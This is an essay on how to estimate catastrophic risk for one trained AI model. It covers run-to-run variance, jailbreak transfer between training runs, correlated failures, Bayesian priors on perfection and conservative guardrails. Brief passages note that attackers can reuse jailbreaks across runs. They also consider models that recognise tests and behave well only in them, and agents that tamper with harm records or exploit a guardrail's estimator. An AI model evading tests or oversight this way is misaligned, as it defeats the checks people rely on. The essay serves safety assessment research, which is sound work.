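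A bound on the average does still limit how many runs can be bad. Suppose the recipe risk is at most ε, and let s be the share of runs with a model risk of kε or more. Those runs alone contribute at least s × kε to the average, and the other runs can't contribute less than zero. So

s × kε ≤ R ≤ ε, and therefore s ≤ 1/k

This is Markov's inequality. For an ε of one in a million, it gives the following limits:

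| k | Share of runs, at most | Model risk in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | one in 100,000 or more |
| 100 | 1% | one in 10,000 or more |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | one in 1,000 or more |
| 1,000,000 | one in a million | 1 |

No recipe can reach all of these limits at once. If 10% of runs had a risk of one in 100,000, they would account for the whole average, and every other run would need to have zero risk. Recipe B, with its one bad run in a million, reaches only the last limit.

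If a developer sets k to 20, the model risk is below one in 50,000 in at least 95% of runs. This bound is 20 times weaker than the bound on the average. The inequality doesn't show whether the developer's own run is one of the 95%, or how large its risk is if it isn't.

Key generation also happens once, and cryptographers don't worry much about it. If an attacker's average chance of forging a signature is 2⁻¹²⁸, then by Markov's inequality with k = 2⁶⁴, at most one key in 18 quintillion gives that attacker a chance of 2⁻⁶⁴ or more. Practically everyone who generates a key can ignore that possibility. For a recipe risk of one in a million, the same calculation allows as many as one run in a thousand to have a risk of one in a thousand or more. The objection therefore matters mainly because the bounds anyone might hope to get for training are so much weaker.

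### When tests of the weights should replace the average

Once the model exists, the developer can test it and narrow the group of runs to average over. Suppose 1% of a recipe's runs produce a model with a one in 10,000 risk of failure per query, and the rest produce models that never fail. The recipe risk is therefore one in a million per query. The developer then runs 30,000 test queries on the model.

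Out of a million runs, 10,000 would produce a bad model. About 498 of these would pass all 30,000 tests by luck, along with all 990,000 good models. Among the runs that pass, only 0.05% are bad, and the average risk is about one in 20 million. If the model fails once, it must be bad, and its risk is one in 10,000. After testing, one in a million is therefore about 20 times too high for this model if it passed and 100 times too low if it failed.

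The average over runs that pass is still a frequency, but it covers a smaller set of runs. Popov and colleagues describe the equivalent for software in terms of belief, in which one starts with an estimate based on the record of the development process and updates it with evidence about the finished program.

How much the tests change the risk estimate depends on how much the runs differ in risk and how much more likely bad models are than good ones to fail them. Every model from Recipe A has the same risk, so a test failure wouldn't change the estimate. If every bad model in the example could recognize the tests and behave well in them, all 10,000 runs would pass, and their average risk would still be one in a million. A developer who doesn't trust the tests can therefore still use the recipe risk, if anyone can estimate it.

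The average also has to change when a developer trains several models and releases the best one. Selection is then part of the procedure, so the relevant average is over the models the developer would release.

### Runs that look alike on ordinary tests

Whether R is a good guide to one model depends on how much the runs differ. Evidence from ordinary test data suggests they differ little. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks with identical settings to classify small photographs from a standard dataset. Their accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the most and least accurate networks were 1.4 points apart.

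Most of this variation in accuracy was luck with the particular test images. Jordan split the test set in half and found that the top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02% better than average on the other. A network's errors on different images were almost independent. For example, about 36% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly and 61% another, and 21.8% got both right, close to the 22.0% that independence predicts. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the standard deviation in accuracy would be only 0.033 percentage points.

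The average over runs therefore describes each model's ordinary accuracy well. It is less reassuring for a one-in-a-million risk, because a difference of 0.033 percentage points is 330 in a million. Two models that count as equally accurate could easily differ by a factor of 100 in how often they fail catastrophically.

The runs also differ more on unfamiliar inputs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, and estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches. D'Amour and Heller had reported the same pattern in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021). They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. All 50 did almost equally well on the standard test, but their performance varied orders of magnitude more on some sets of blurred or otherwise corrupted images. Models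 that detect eye disease also varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test.

D'Amour and Heller call a training procedure underspecified when many different models do well on the standard test and nothing in the procedure determines how the one it produces will behave outside that test.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with two billion weights six times, changing only the seed. The share of words the models got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data, and by 8.57 points on a different collection. The model that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the unfamiliar ones, so the ordinary test score would have been a poor way to choose a run.

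### Which jailbreaks work on which run

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much safety failures depend on the training run. They started with billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained (trained to predict text) on 25 different datasets, which the paper calls "data recipes". Each dataset had been used for three pretraining runs with different seeds. Chang and colleagues then gave each of these 75 models the same safety training, called post-training, twice with different seeds, which produced 150 models.

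The researchers collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and an automated judge classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The share of non-refusals estimates the per-input risk, with non-refusal standing in for catastrophe. They then calculated the correlation of these shares across prompts for pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

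| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only 0.032 more. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Each run also left a recognizable pattern in its models' results. From one model's results, the researchers could always identify the other model from the same pretraining run among all 75 runs, and with only 50 random prompts they could do so 98% of the time.

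These differences matter to someone who tests one model and wants to apply the results to another. The researchers tested 91 jailbreak templates, which are reusable wordings that can carry any harmful request. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of cases when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data.

The title is a little exaggerated, since a correlation of 0.811 is still high. On the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model, a model from another run on the same data broke 93% as often. An attacker could develop attacks on one model and expect most of the strongest to work on the other. A defender who fixed only the prompts that broke the first model would miss some that break the second.

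The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

This is compatible with the correlations, which measure whether two models fail on the same prompts, not whether they fail equally often. The intervals are wide, but the best estimate is that half the variation in overall failure rates was between models with the same pretraining data.

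A single model's result was typically 3.4 percentage points away from the average for its data, about as much as the averages for different datasets varied (3.5 points). The single result and the average were therefore equally poor estimates of each other. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time.

The judge missed many refusals, putting the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which a check against human labels lowered to 28%. Similar mistakes on two similar models could have inflated their correlation, so two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models. With their labels, the correlation was still higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs. The difference was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels for the same answers.

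### The same seed does not give the same model

A pretraining seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. If it also fixed the result, a developer could publish the recipe and the seed, and a regulator could recreate the model to check it. Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed fixes the result by repeating one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed. They confirmed that the starting weights were identical to the last bit.

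For this dataset, the average correlation was 0.985 between models from the same run, 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds, and 0.844 among the original run and its two repeats. The repeats were thus only slightly more similar to the original, and to each other, than runs with different seeds were. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no measurable difference.

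The researchers traced the divergence with three short runs from one seed. The weights differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after one training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. The likely cause is the same kind of rounding difference in graphics processors (GPUs) that makes answers vary at temperature zero, though the researchers didn't isolate it. By the end of the first full repeat, after more than 69,000 steps, the distance between its weights and the original run's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

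Training with the same seed can produce a different model each time, unlike generating a cryptographic key, where the same random numbers always give the same key. A claim about "this recipe with this seed" therefore still describes many possible models. A regulator who repeated the training would be testing a different model from the developer's, unless the developer had used software that performs every calculation in a fixed order.

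### Variation from later training

Companies often fine-tune an existing model, training it a little more for their own purposes. This adds another training run, with its own randomness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary, harmless questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests.

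Fine-tuning made the models comply substantially more often in every case, but how much more depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a model with a billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests after fine-tuning with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference may come from random sampling, since the researchers drew answers at temperature 0.7 and found noticeable variation even when they tested the same fine-tuned model repeatedly.

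*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters. Training it to answer in a particular style increased stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three different seeds. Testing one of the trained models again changed its result by only 0.013 points, far less than the differences between seeds. But the two smaller increases were not statistically significant, and three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

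### How far results from small models carry

The largest models in Chang and colleagues' experiment have a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Sharing a pretraining run increased agreement by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. These results show no sign of the effect disappearing, but three small model sizes are a weak basis for predicting the effect in models hundreds of times larger.

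Ginjala and colleagues repeated their comparison with three seeds on a speech model with eight billion parameters, four times the size of the earlier one. The results again varied much more between seeds on unfamiliar recordings (2.66 percentage points) than on familiar ones (0.06). When they roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the seed became less important than the design choice they were comparing it with for most measures of fairness between groups of speakers. More data doesn't always reduce the variation between seeds, since going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings had increased it.

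Commercial models also get more safety training than Chang and colleagues gave theirs, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. This could make the runs more alike by correcting whatever failures each one has, or less alike by adding another source of randomness, and the experiments don't show which. They also concern failures that happen in a large share of answers. We can't infer how much a one-in-a-million failure rate would vary between runs from how much a 28% rate varies.

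Directly measuring a one-in-a-million chance that a training run produces a bad model is not feasible. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need three million good runs, with no bad ones, to be 95% confident that the chance is no higher than that. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Three million such runs would take 100,000 GPUs 51 years. With three good runs, which is as many as most of these experiments have, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs is 63%.

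The experiments show that, in small models, runs of the same recipe can differ enough to matter in how often and where they fail. Nobody has shown that these differences disappear in large models. A developer who relies on a recipe risk for one model therefore has to supply evidence that the runs are alike.

### Two programs that fail on the same input

Software engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems more reliable, they had separate teams write programs for the same task and ran the programs side by side. They hoped the programs would fail independently, so that two programs that each failed once in 10,000 uses would fail together only once in 100 million.

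Eckhardt and Lee explained why this was too optimistic. They treated each program as a random draw from the population of programs that programmers might write for the task, just as a trained model is a draw from the models a recipe might produce. Let d(x) be the share of this population that fails on input x. For models, d(x) is the per-input risk averaged over training runs. With inputs drawn from D, the average risk of one program is

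R = average of d(x)

If two programs are independent draws, the chance that both fail on a given x is d(x)². Averaging over inputs gives the chance that both fail:

average of d(x)² = R² + variance of d(x)

The second step uses the usual formula for variance, the average of the square minus the square of the average. Independent failures would give R² alone, so the failures are independent only if d(x) is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than independent programs would, even if the teams never communicate.

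Each of Recipe C's models fails on one in a million inputs, but the description doesn't specify whether different runs fail on the same ones. If the failing inputs are drawn independently at random for each run, d(x) is one in a million everywhere, and two models fail together with a probability of one in a trillion. If every run fails on the same inputs, d(x) is 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere. The probability that two models fail together is then still one in a million, so the second model is useless as a backup.

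Adding programs can increase the risk of error on inputs that most programs get wrong. When three programs vote, the majority is wrong on input x with probability 3d(x)² − 2d(x)³, which is 2.8% when d(x) is 10% but 64.8% when d(x) is 60%.

Popov and colleagues discuss the best-known test of independence, an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Students at two universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs to recognize incoming missiles from radar data, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. On average, a program failed in about seven of every 10,000 cases. A pair with one program from each university failed together in about one of every 92,000 cases. That is 30 times as often as it would have if failures were independent, but only 1/64 as often as a single program failed.

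Popov and colleagues warn against applying either ratio to other projects. If both programs became 100 times more reliable and the factor of 30 stayed constant, they would fail together about once in a billion cases. If the factor of 64 stayed constant instead, they would fail together about once in 10 million.

Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs written by AI coding agents and found 429 inputs on which at least two failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

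Building the programs with different methods can help, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. Popov and colleagues note that two programs could then fail together less often than independence predicts, or never. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that different pretraining data may not be enough to produce this effect. Models pretrained on different data had a correlation of 0.779, only slightly below that of two runs on the same data, though all the models had received the same safety training.

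Eckhardt and Lee's formula also gives an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written. Two particular programs that each fail once in 10,000 uses could fail on exactly the same inputs, or have no failing inputs in common.

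## Probability as a degree of belief about the one model

Whether a model is dangerous is settled once its training ends. If some input would make it help a user build a weapon, that is already true, even if nobody ever finds the input. So, as with the covered coin, "this model has a 2% chance of being dangerous" can only describe the evidence. Someone who could read the weights perfectly would put the chance at 0% or 100%, even though the model would be the same.

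Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call this "uncertainty about the world", which more evidence can reduce, as opposed to "uncertainty in the world", which it can't.

Degrees of belief can also take account of evidence that doesn't come from test samples, including doubts about the safety argument itself.

### When the safety argument may be unsound

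Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the report's argument is sound. The one in a billion is only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability the reader wants is

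P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and gives that one in 1,000 as well. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

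The effect is larger for the tiny numbers that AI researchers hope to calculate. Suppose an analysis of a model's weights gives a 10⁻¹² chance of catastrophe in its first year. An analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is unsound, perhaps because real inputs differ from the assumed D, and that if it is unsound, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The analyst's probability of catastrophe is then about one in 10,000. Improving the calculation to lower 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁰ would not noticeably change that probability, but halving the chance that the analysis is unsound would halve it.

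Ord and colleagues use retraction rates in published science as evidence about P(not A). Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and one statistical model put the rate at 0.1–1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher, though physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers.

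The main example is the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. An influential paper had put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The argument did contain an error, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far, which any living observer would see even if such disasters were common. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. Their corrected argument gave a lower bound than the original, 10⁻¹² per year, so this error had not concealed a danger.

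*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure for a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist who had worked on its safety spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. Someone who thinks the safety argument has even a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed can accept that figure only if they also think the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10⁻³⁶.

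The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), for which there is often almost no evidence. A critic could use the formula to make anything look dangerous, even dropping a pencil, since the argument that it is safe could be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil to a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply doesn't help a developer whose model could plausibly cause serious harm.

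A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's estimate of one in a billion, but it can be lower by at most one in a billion and could be higher by far more. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that readers should take reports at face value should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

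Independent arguments reduce the doubt. The main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider has three parts, and the later parts apply even if the earlier ones fail. If each had a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. Arguments about a model would often be less independent. For example, ordinary tests and an analysis of the weights could both rely on the same mistaken assumption about which inputs the model will receive.

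### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby apply a similar idea to software. They call a program "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs, though it may still have trivial bugs. Their "probability of perfection" is the probability that a given program is perfect.

The idea came partly from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 per demand. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim of perfection is at least believable.

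The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect backup, which is that it fails whenever the main system does. Then

Pr(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying p_A by p_B is valid here, although multiplying failure probabilities was wrong for Eckhardt and Lee's pairs of programs, which tended to fail together on hard inputs. Imperfection is a property of the whole backup, so if p_A and p_B are known, learning that the main system has failed on a hard input doesn't make the backup more likely to be imperfect.

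An assessor doesn't know them, though, and a failure of the main system might suggest that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both systems. With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that is C, which better shutdown systems can't reduce. British assessors often refuse to accept any claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, for much the same reason that Ord and colleagues distrust a calculated probability of one in a billion.

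The probability p_B that the backup is imperfect can be read as a frequency or a degree of belief. As a frequency, it is the share of imperfect programs among those that this kind of development process might produce for the task, much like a recipe risk. Littlewood and Rushby find this interpretation "a little harder" to give than the one for p_A, and in practice they ask for the assessor's degree of belief that this particular backup has a fault.

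Claims of perfection are attractive for systems that must run for a long time. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) considers flight-critical software that has to work on 3.6 million flights. If it fails once in 10 million flights, it has only a 70% chance of completing them all without a failure. If it has a 90% probability of perfection, the chance is at least 90%, however many flights there are. But that probability doesn't limit how bad the software could be if it isn't perfect. For example, the software that guided the first Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the rocket, and one realistic test would have revealed the problem.

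Bertolino and Strigini think that a high probability of perfection is believable for very simple programs, or when a proof rules out a specific kind of failure. A large language model is not simple, and if it samples from its whole vocabulary, it is not perfect either, because every harmful answer has some tiny chance of appearing. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suggest "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure probability so close to zero that the difference hardly matters. Even this weaker claim would be easier to defend for a small program that monitors a model and can shut it down than for the model itself.

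### What a thousand clean tests should do to a belief

Bayes' rule turns a prior, which is the belief before testing, into a posterior, the belief afterwards. It does this by giving more weight to the possibilities that made the test results likely. Suppose a tester thinks at first that a model's failure probability p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and then sees n clean tests. The chance that the model survives m more uses is

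∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean tests, the model has about a 50% chance of getting through 1,000 more uses without failing, and a 0.1% chance of getting through a million. Littlewood and Strigini obtain almost the same result for software that runs continuously. After any period without a failure, an assessor who began in complete ignorance should give even odds that the software will run for as long again without failing, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

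As m grows, the chance of survival falls to zero, because the uniform prior gives no weight to a failure probability of exactly zero. The tester was therefore certain from the start that the model would fail eventually, and no number of clean tests can change that.

Now suppose the tester puts half the prior on "never fails" and spreads the other half uniformly. A model that never fails is certain to pass n tests, while the uniform half gives a probability of 1/(n + 1). After the tests, the probability that the model never fails is therefore

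½ / (½ + ½ · 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The remaining 1/(n + 2) is the chance that the model ever fails, however long people use it. After 1,000 tests without a failure, that chance is about 0.1%.

Both of these priors are easy to work with but have little else to recommend them. Strigini and Povyakalo keep only the probability of perfection and choose the rest of the prior to give the worst prediction. They prove that the worst case puts all the remaining weight on one failure probability, low enough for the model to pass the tests and high enough to matter in use. With half the prior on perfection and 1,000 clean tests, the worst failure probability is about one in 1,100 for a prediction over 1,000 more uses and about one in 130,000 for a million. The table gives the chance of at least one failure after 1,000 clean tests.

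| Prior | In 1 more use | In 1,000 more | In a million more | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Half "never fails", half uniform | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Half "never fails", worst case for the rest | 0.03% | 17% | 49.8% | up to 50% |

The 0.1% in the middle row thus depends on the uniform half of the prior as well as on the weight given to perfection. A uniform prior implies that a model which can fail probably does so often enough for 1,000 tests to reveal it. If the prior instead assumes that an imperfect model fails once in a billion uses, 1,000 clean tests provide almost no evidence of perfection, and the chance that the model eventually fails remains close to 50%.

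A more pessimistic prior doesn't always give a more pessimistic prediction. If the tester thinks that an imperfect model fails every time, a single test without a failure will make the tester certain that the model is perfect.

All these results assume that tests and later uses are independent draws from the same input distribution, and that the weights don't change. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection as never failing "in a specific operating environment", so a program that meets this definition may still fail in a different environment.

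A model that recognizes tests breaks the assumption. Suppose a tester gives a 1% prior to the model behaving well in every test and failing in use, and divides the other 99% equally between "never fails" and the uniform prior. A thousand clean tests raise the 1% to about 2%. These tests nearly rule out ordinary faulty models, but they can't count against a model that always passes. More tests of the same kind would leave the probability at about 2%, which is 20 times the eventual risk in the middle row of the table.

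Tests that resemble one another too closely cause a similar problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who thinks the test outcomes may not be independent. A long clean run could then mean that the software is reliable, or that every test has repeated the result of the first. Further clean tests can eventually reduce confidence that the failure rate is low, because the second explanation becomes more probable. This happens only if the assessor has ruled out the possibility that the software is perfect.

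### Uncertainty that only computing could remove

Testers are uncertain because they have too few observations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a case in which the analyst has a complete description of the system and lacks only computing time. Someone draws a function at random from a collection in which half the functions output 0 on every input, and the other half output 1 on a single input out of N and 0 on the rest. The analyst can read the function's code, but determining which kind it is would take an infeasible amount of computation.

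A reasonable estimate of the chance that the function outputs 1 on a random input is

½ × 0 + ½ × 1/N = 1/(2N)

This probability is correct as an average over functions from the collection. It doesn't match the frequency for the function being analyzed, because the true share of inputs on which that function outputs 1 is either 0 or 1/N. For that function, the probability can only express a belief about a mathematical fact. Whether the function ever outputs 1 follows from its code, just as the millionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi.

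A method that always has to give the exact frequency for some set of inputs it has constructed would have to answer 0 here, because it can't find the input that produces a 1. ARC concludes that a good estimator must sometimes give weight to logically impossible outcomes when nobody can feasibly show that they are impossible.

ARC's other example uses 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula combines true-or-false variables into clauses of at most three parts. A clause holds if at least one of its parts does, and the formula holds only if every clause does. Computer scientists widely believe that even approximating the share of assignments that make a formula true is infeasible in general. ARC gives three ways to make a reasonable guess:

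1. Treat the clauses as independent. A clause with three different variables fails on one assignment in eight, so with C such clauses the estimate is (7/8)^C.
2. Take account of how many variables are true. If most variables appear without a "not", an assignment with many true variables tends to satisfy many clauses at once. The method makes a separate estimate for each number of true variables, still treating the clauses as independent, then averages the results.
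3. Take account of each variable's balance. If one variable appears without a "not" in 20 clauses, setting it to true satisfies all 20, which happens in half of all assignments. Independence would give 7%. The method combines such adjustments by linear regression.

The formula "(a or b or c) and (a or b or d)" is true for 13 of the 16 assignments, or 81%. Method 1 gives 77% and method 2 gives 83%. Method 3 has a smaller average squared error than method 2 over random formulas, but it can return values below 0 or above 1, which make no sense as degrees of belief.

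Method 1 gives exactly the right average for formulas chosen at random. It would fail badly on a formula chosen because many assignments satisfy it. A trained network is like the second kind of formula, because training selected it for what it does.

ARC therefore wants as much information about a model as its training process had. Training is an efficient procedure, and it had all the information needed to select the model's weights. ARC hopes to run a parallel procedure that starts with an estimate for a random network and updates it at each step with the information that training used. If the model has learned to act catastrophically on purpose, something in that information should reveal it. The estimate wouldn't have to be correct about every hard puzzle a network might contain. It would only have to account for any information that was available to the model or its training. Nobody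 has yet built an estimator that does this for a real model.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A developer could act on the worst possibility that the evidence hasn't ruled out, instead of averaging over all of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the risk is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people when one of them has the correct theory of the world but nobody knows who. A majority vote could overrule the one who is right. If the committee does only what its most worried member considers safe, the true risk can't be higher than that member's estimate.

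The guardrail gives each theory a posterior weight and drops the least plausible ones. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all more plausible ones. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

Here is an invented example with three theories:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 90% | 9% | 1% |
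| Chance that the action causes harm | 0.01% | 2% | 50% |

The average over the theories is 0.69%. Setting α to 5% excludes theory 3 and gives a bound of 2%, while setting it to 0.05% keeps all three theories and gives a bound of 50%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is no lower than the true chance of harm, for every action and at every time. Here the 1 − δ ranges over the streams of data that the true theory could have produced. The theory stays fixed while the data vary, much as the model stays fixed in a 95% bound from testing. Although the method uses Bayesian beliefs, its guarantee is therefore about how often the method would succeed. The chance of harm inside the bound is a different probability, which the true theory assigns to one action in one situation.

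The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the original list with a weight above zero. The developer must also know a minimum for that weight to choose α. If the minimum is 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.05%, and the bound in the example is 50%. With infinitely many theories, no positive minimum applies to all of them, because their weights add up to 1.

A stronger result holds if the data are independent draws from one distribution. With enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's data usually aren't independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

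The researchers tested the guardrails in a small game. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of harm. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

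The method also needs data that show what counts as harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theory "harm has occurred" from the theory "the records show that harm has occurred". A small enough α tends to keep both on the list, which could stop an agent from tampering with the records if the guardrail treats tampering as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave several practical problems open, including how to compute the posterior weights for realistic theories. A neural network might have to estimate them, and the agent could then learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

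### The frequentist's objections

Richard von Mises, who developed one of the main frequency theories, held that it makes no sense to speak of one person's probability of dying in the coming year, because only a large group has a death rate. On this view, "this model has a 2% chance of being dangerous" is meaningless, since there is only one such model.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a version of this objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers have to work with rough probabilities from experts. This is a good reason to use degrees of belief, though it doesn't make any particular number accurate.

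Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability can be a propensity, a physical tendency of a particular set-up to produce an outcome, even if the set-up occurs only once. A language model about to answer a question seems to have such a tendency, since it computes the probabilities the software uses to draw the answer. A training run may also have a propensity to produce a dangerous model. But once the run is over, the weights are fixed, so a 2% chance that the finished model is dangerous can't be a propensity.

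Choosing the reference class, the group of cases to count, is a harder problem. Littlewood and Strigini apply the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula to a development process with n successes and no failures. If a company has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the formula gives the next model a 4.5% chance of causing one. If the class is 2,000 models from all companies, also without a catastrophe, the chance is 0.05%. If the new model can do things that no earlier model could, the class may be empty, in which case the formula gives 50%.

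Hans Reichenbach recommended basing the probability of a single case on the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. For software, Littlewood and Strigini see no convincing way to measure whether a new product is similar enough to earlier ones to belong in the same class. Narrowing the class to this model alone would bring back the problem of the single case.

Treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't avoid the reference class problem, which the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued affects every serious interpretation of probability. ARC's figure of 1/(2N) would change if the function came from a collection in which only one in ten functions ever outputs 1. An analyst can spread belief over several classes but must still decide how much weight to give each.

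People who start with different priors will eventually agree if they see enough evidence and none of them has ruled out the truth. This is the usual reply to the objection about priors, but it doesn't work here because a developer can't collect a series of catastrophes the way anyone can toss a coin thousands of times. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only 1,000 hours. The assessor has to believe nearly that before testing begins.

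A more cautious reply is to use many priors. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) have the assessor state only the probabilities backed by strong evidence, such as a 90% chance that the failure rate is below some value. They then find which of the priors that fit these statements gives the lowest chance of future success. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends this caution to the test records. An assessor who isn't sure which kinds of failure occurred calculates the confidence for each possibility and uses the lowest.

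Salako and Muhammad emphasize that such caution is relative, since the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another. Small departures from the assumption of independent tests can also change the answer considerably. The cautious answer may be too weak to use, like the 50% in the last row of the table of clean tests.

The remaining objection is that nobody can check a single forecast. If a forecaster gives a model a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, either outcome is compatible with that figure. But we can check a large set of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The events can all be different, so the check doesn't require repeating any of them.

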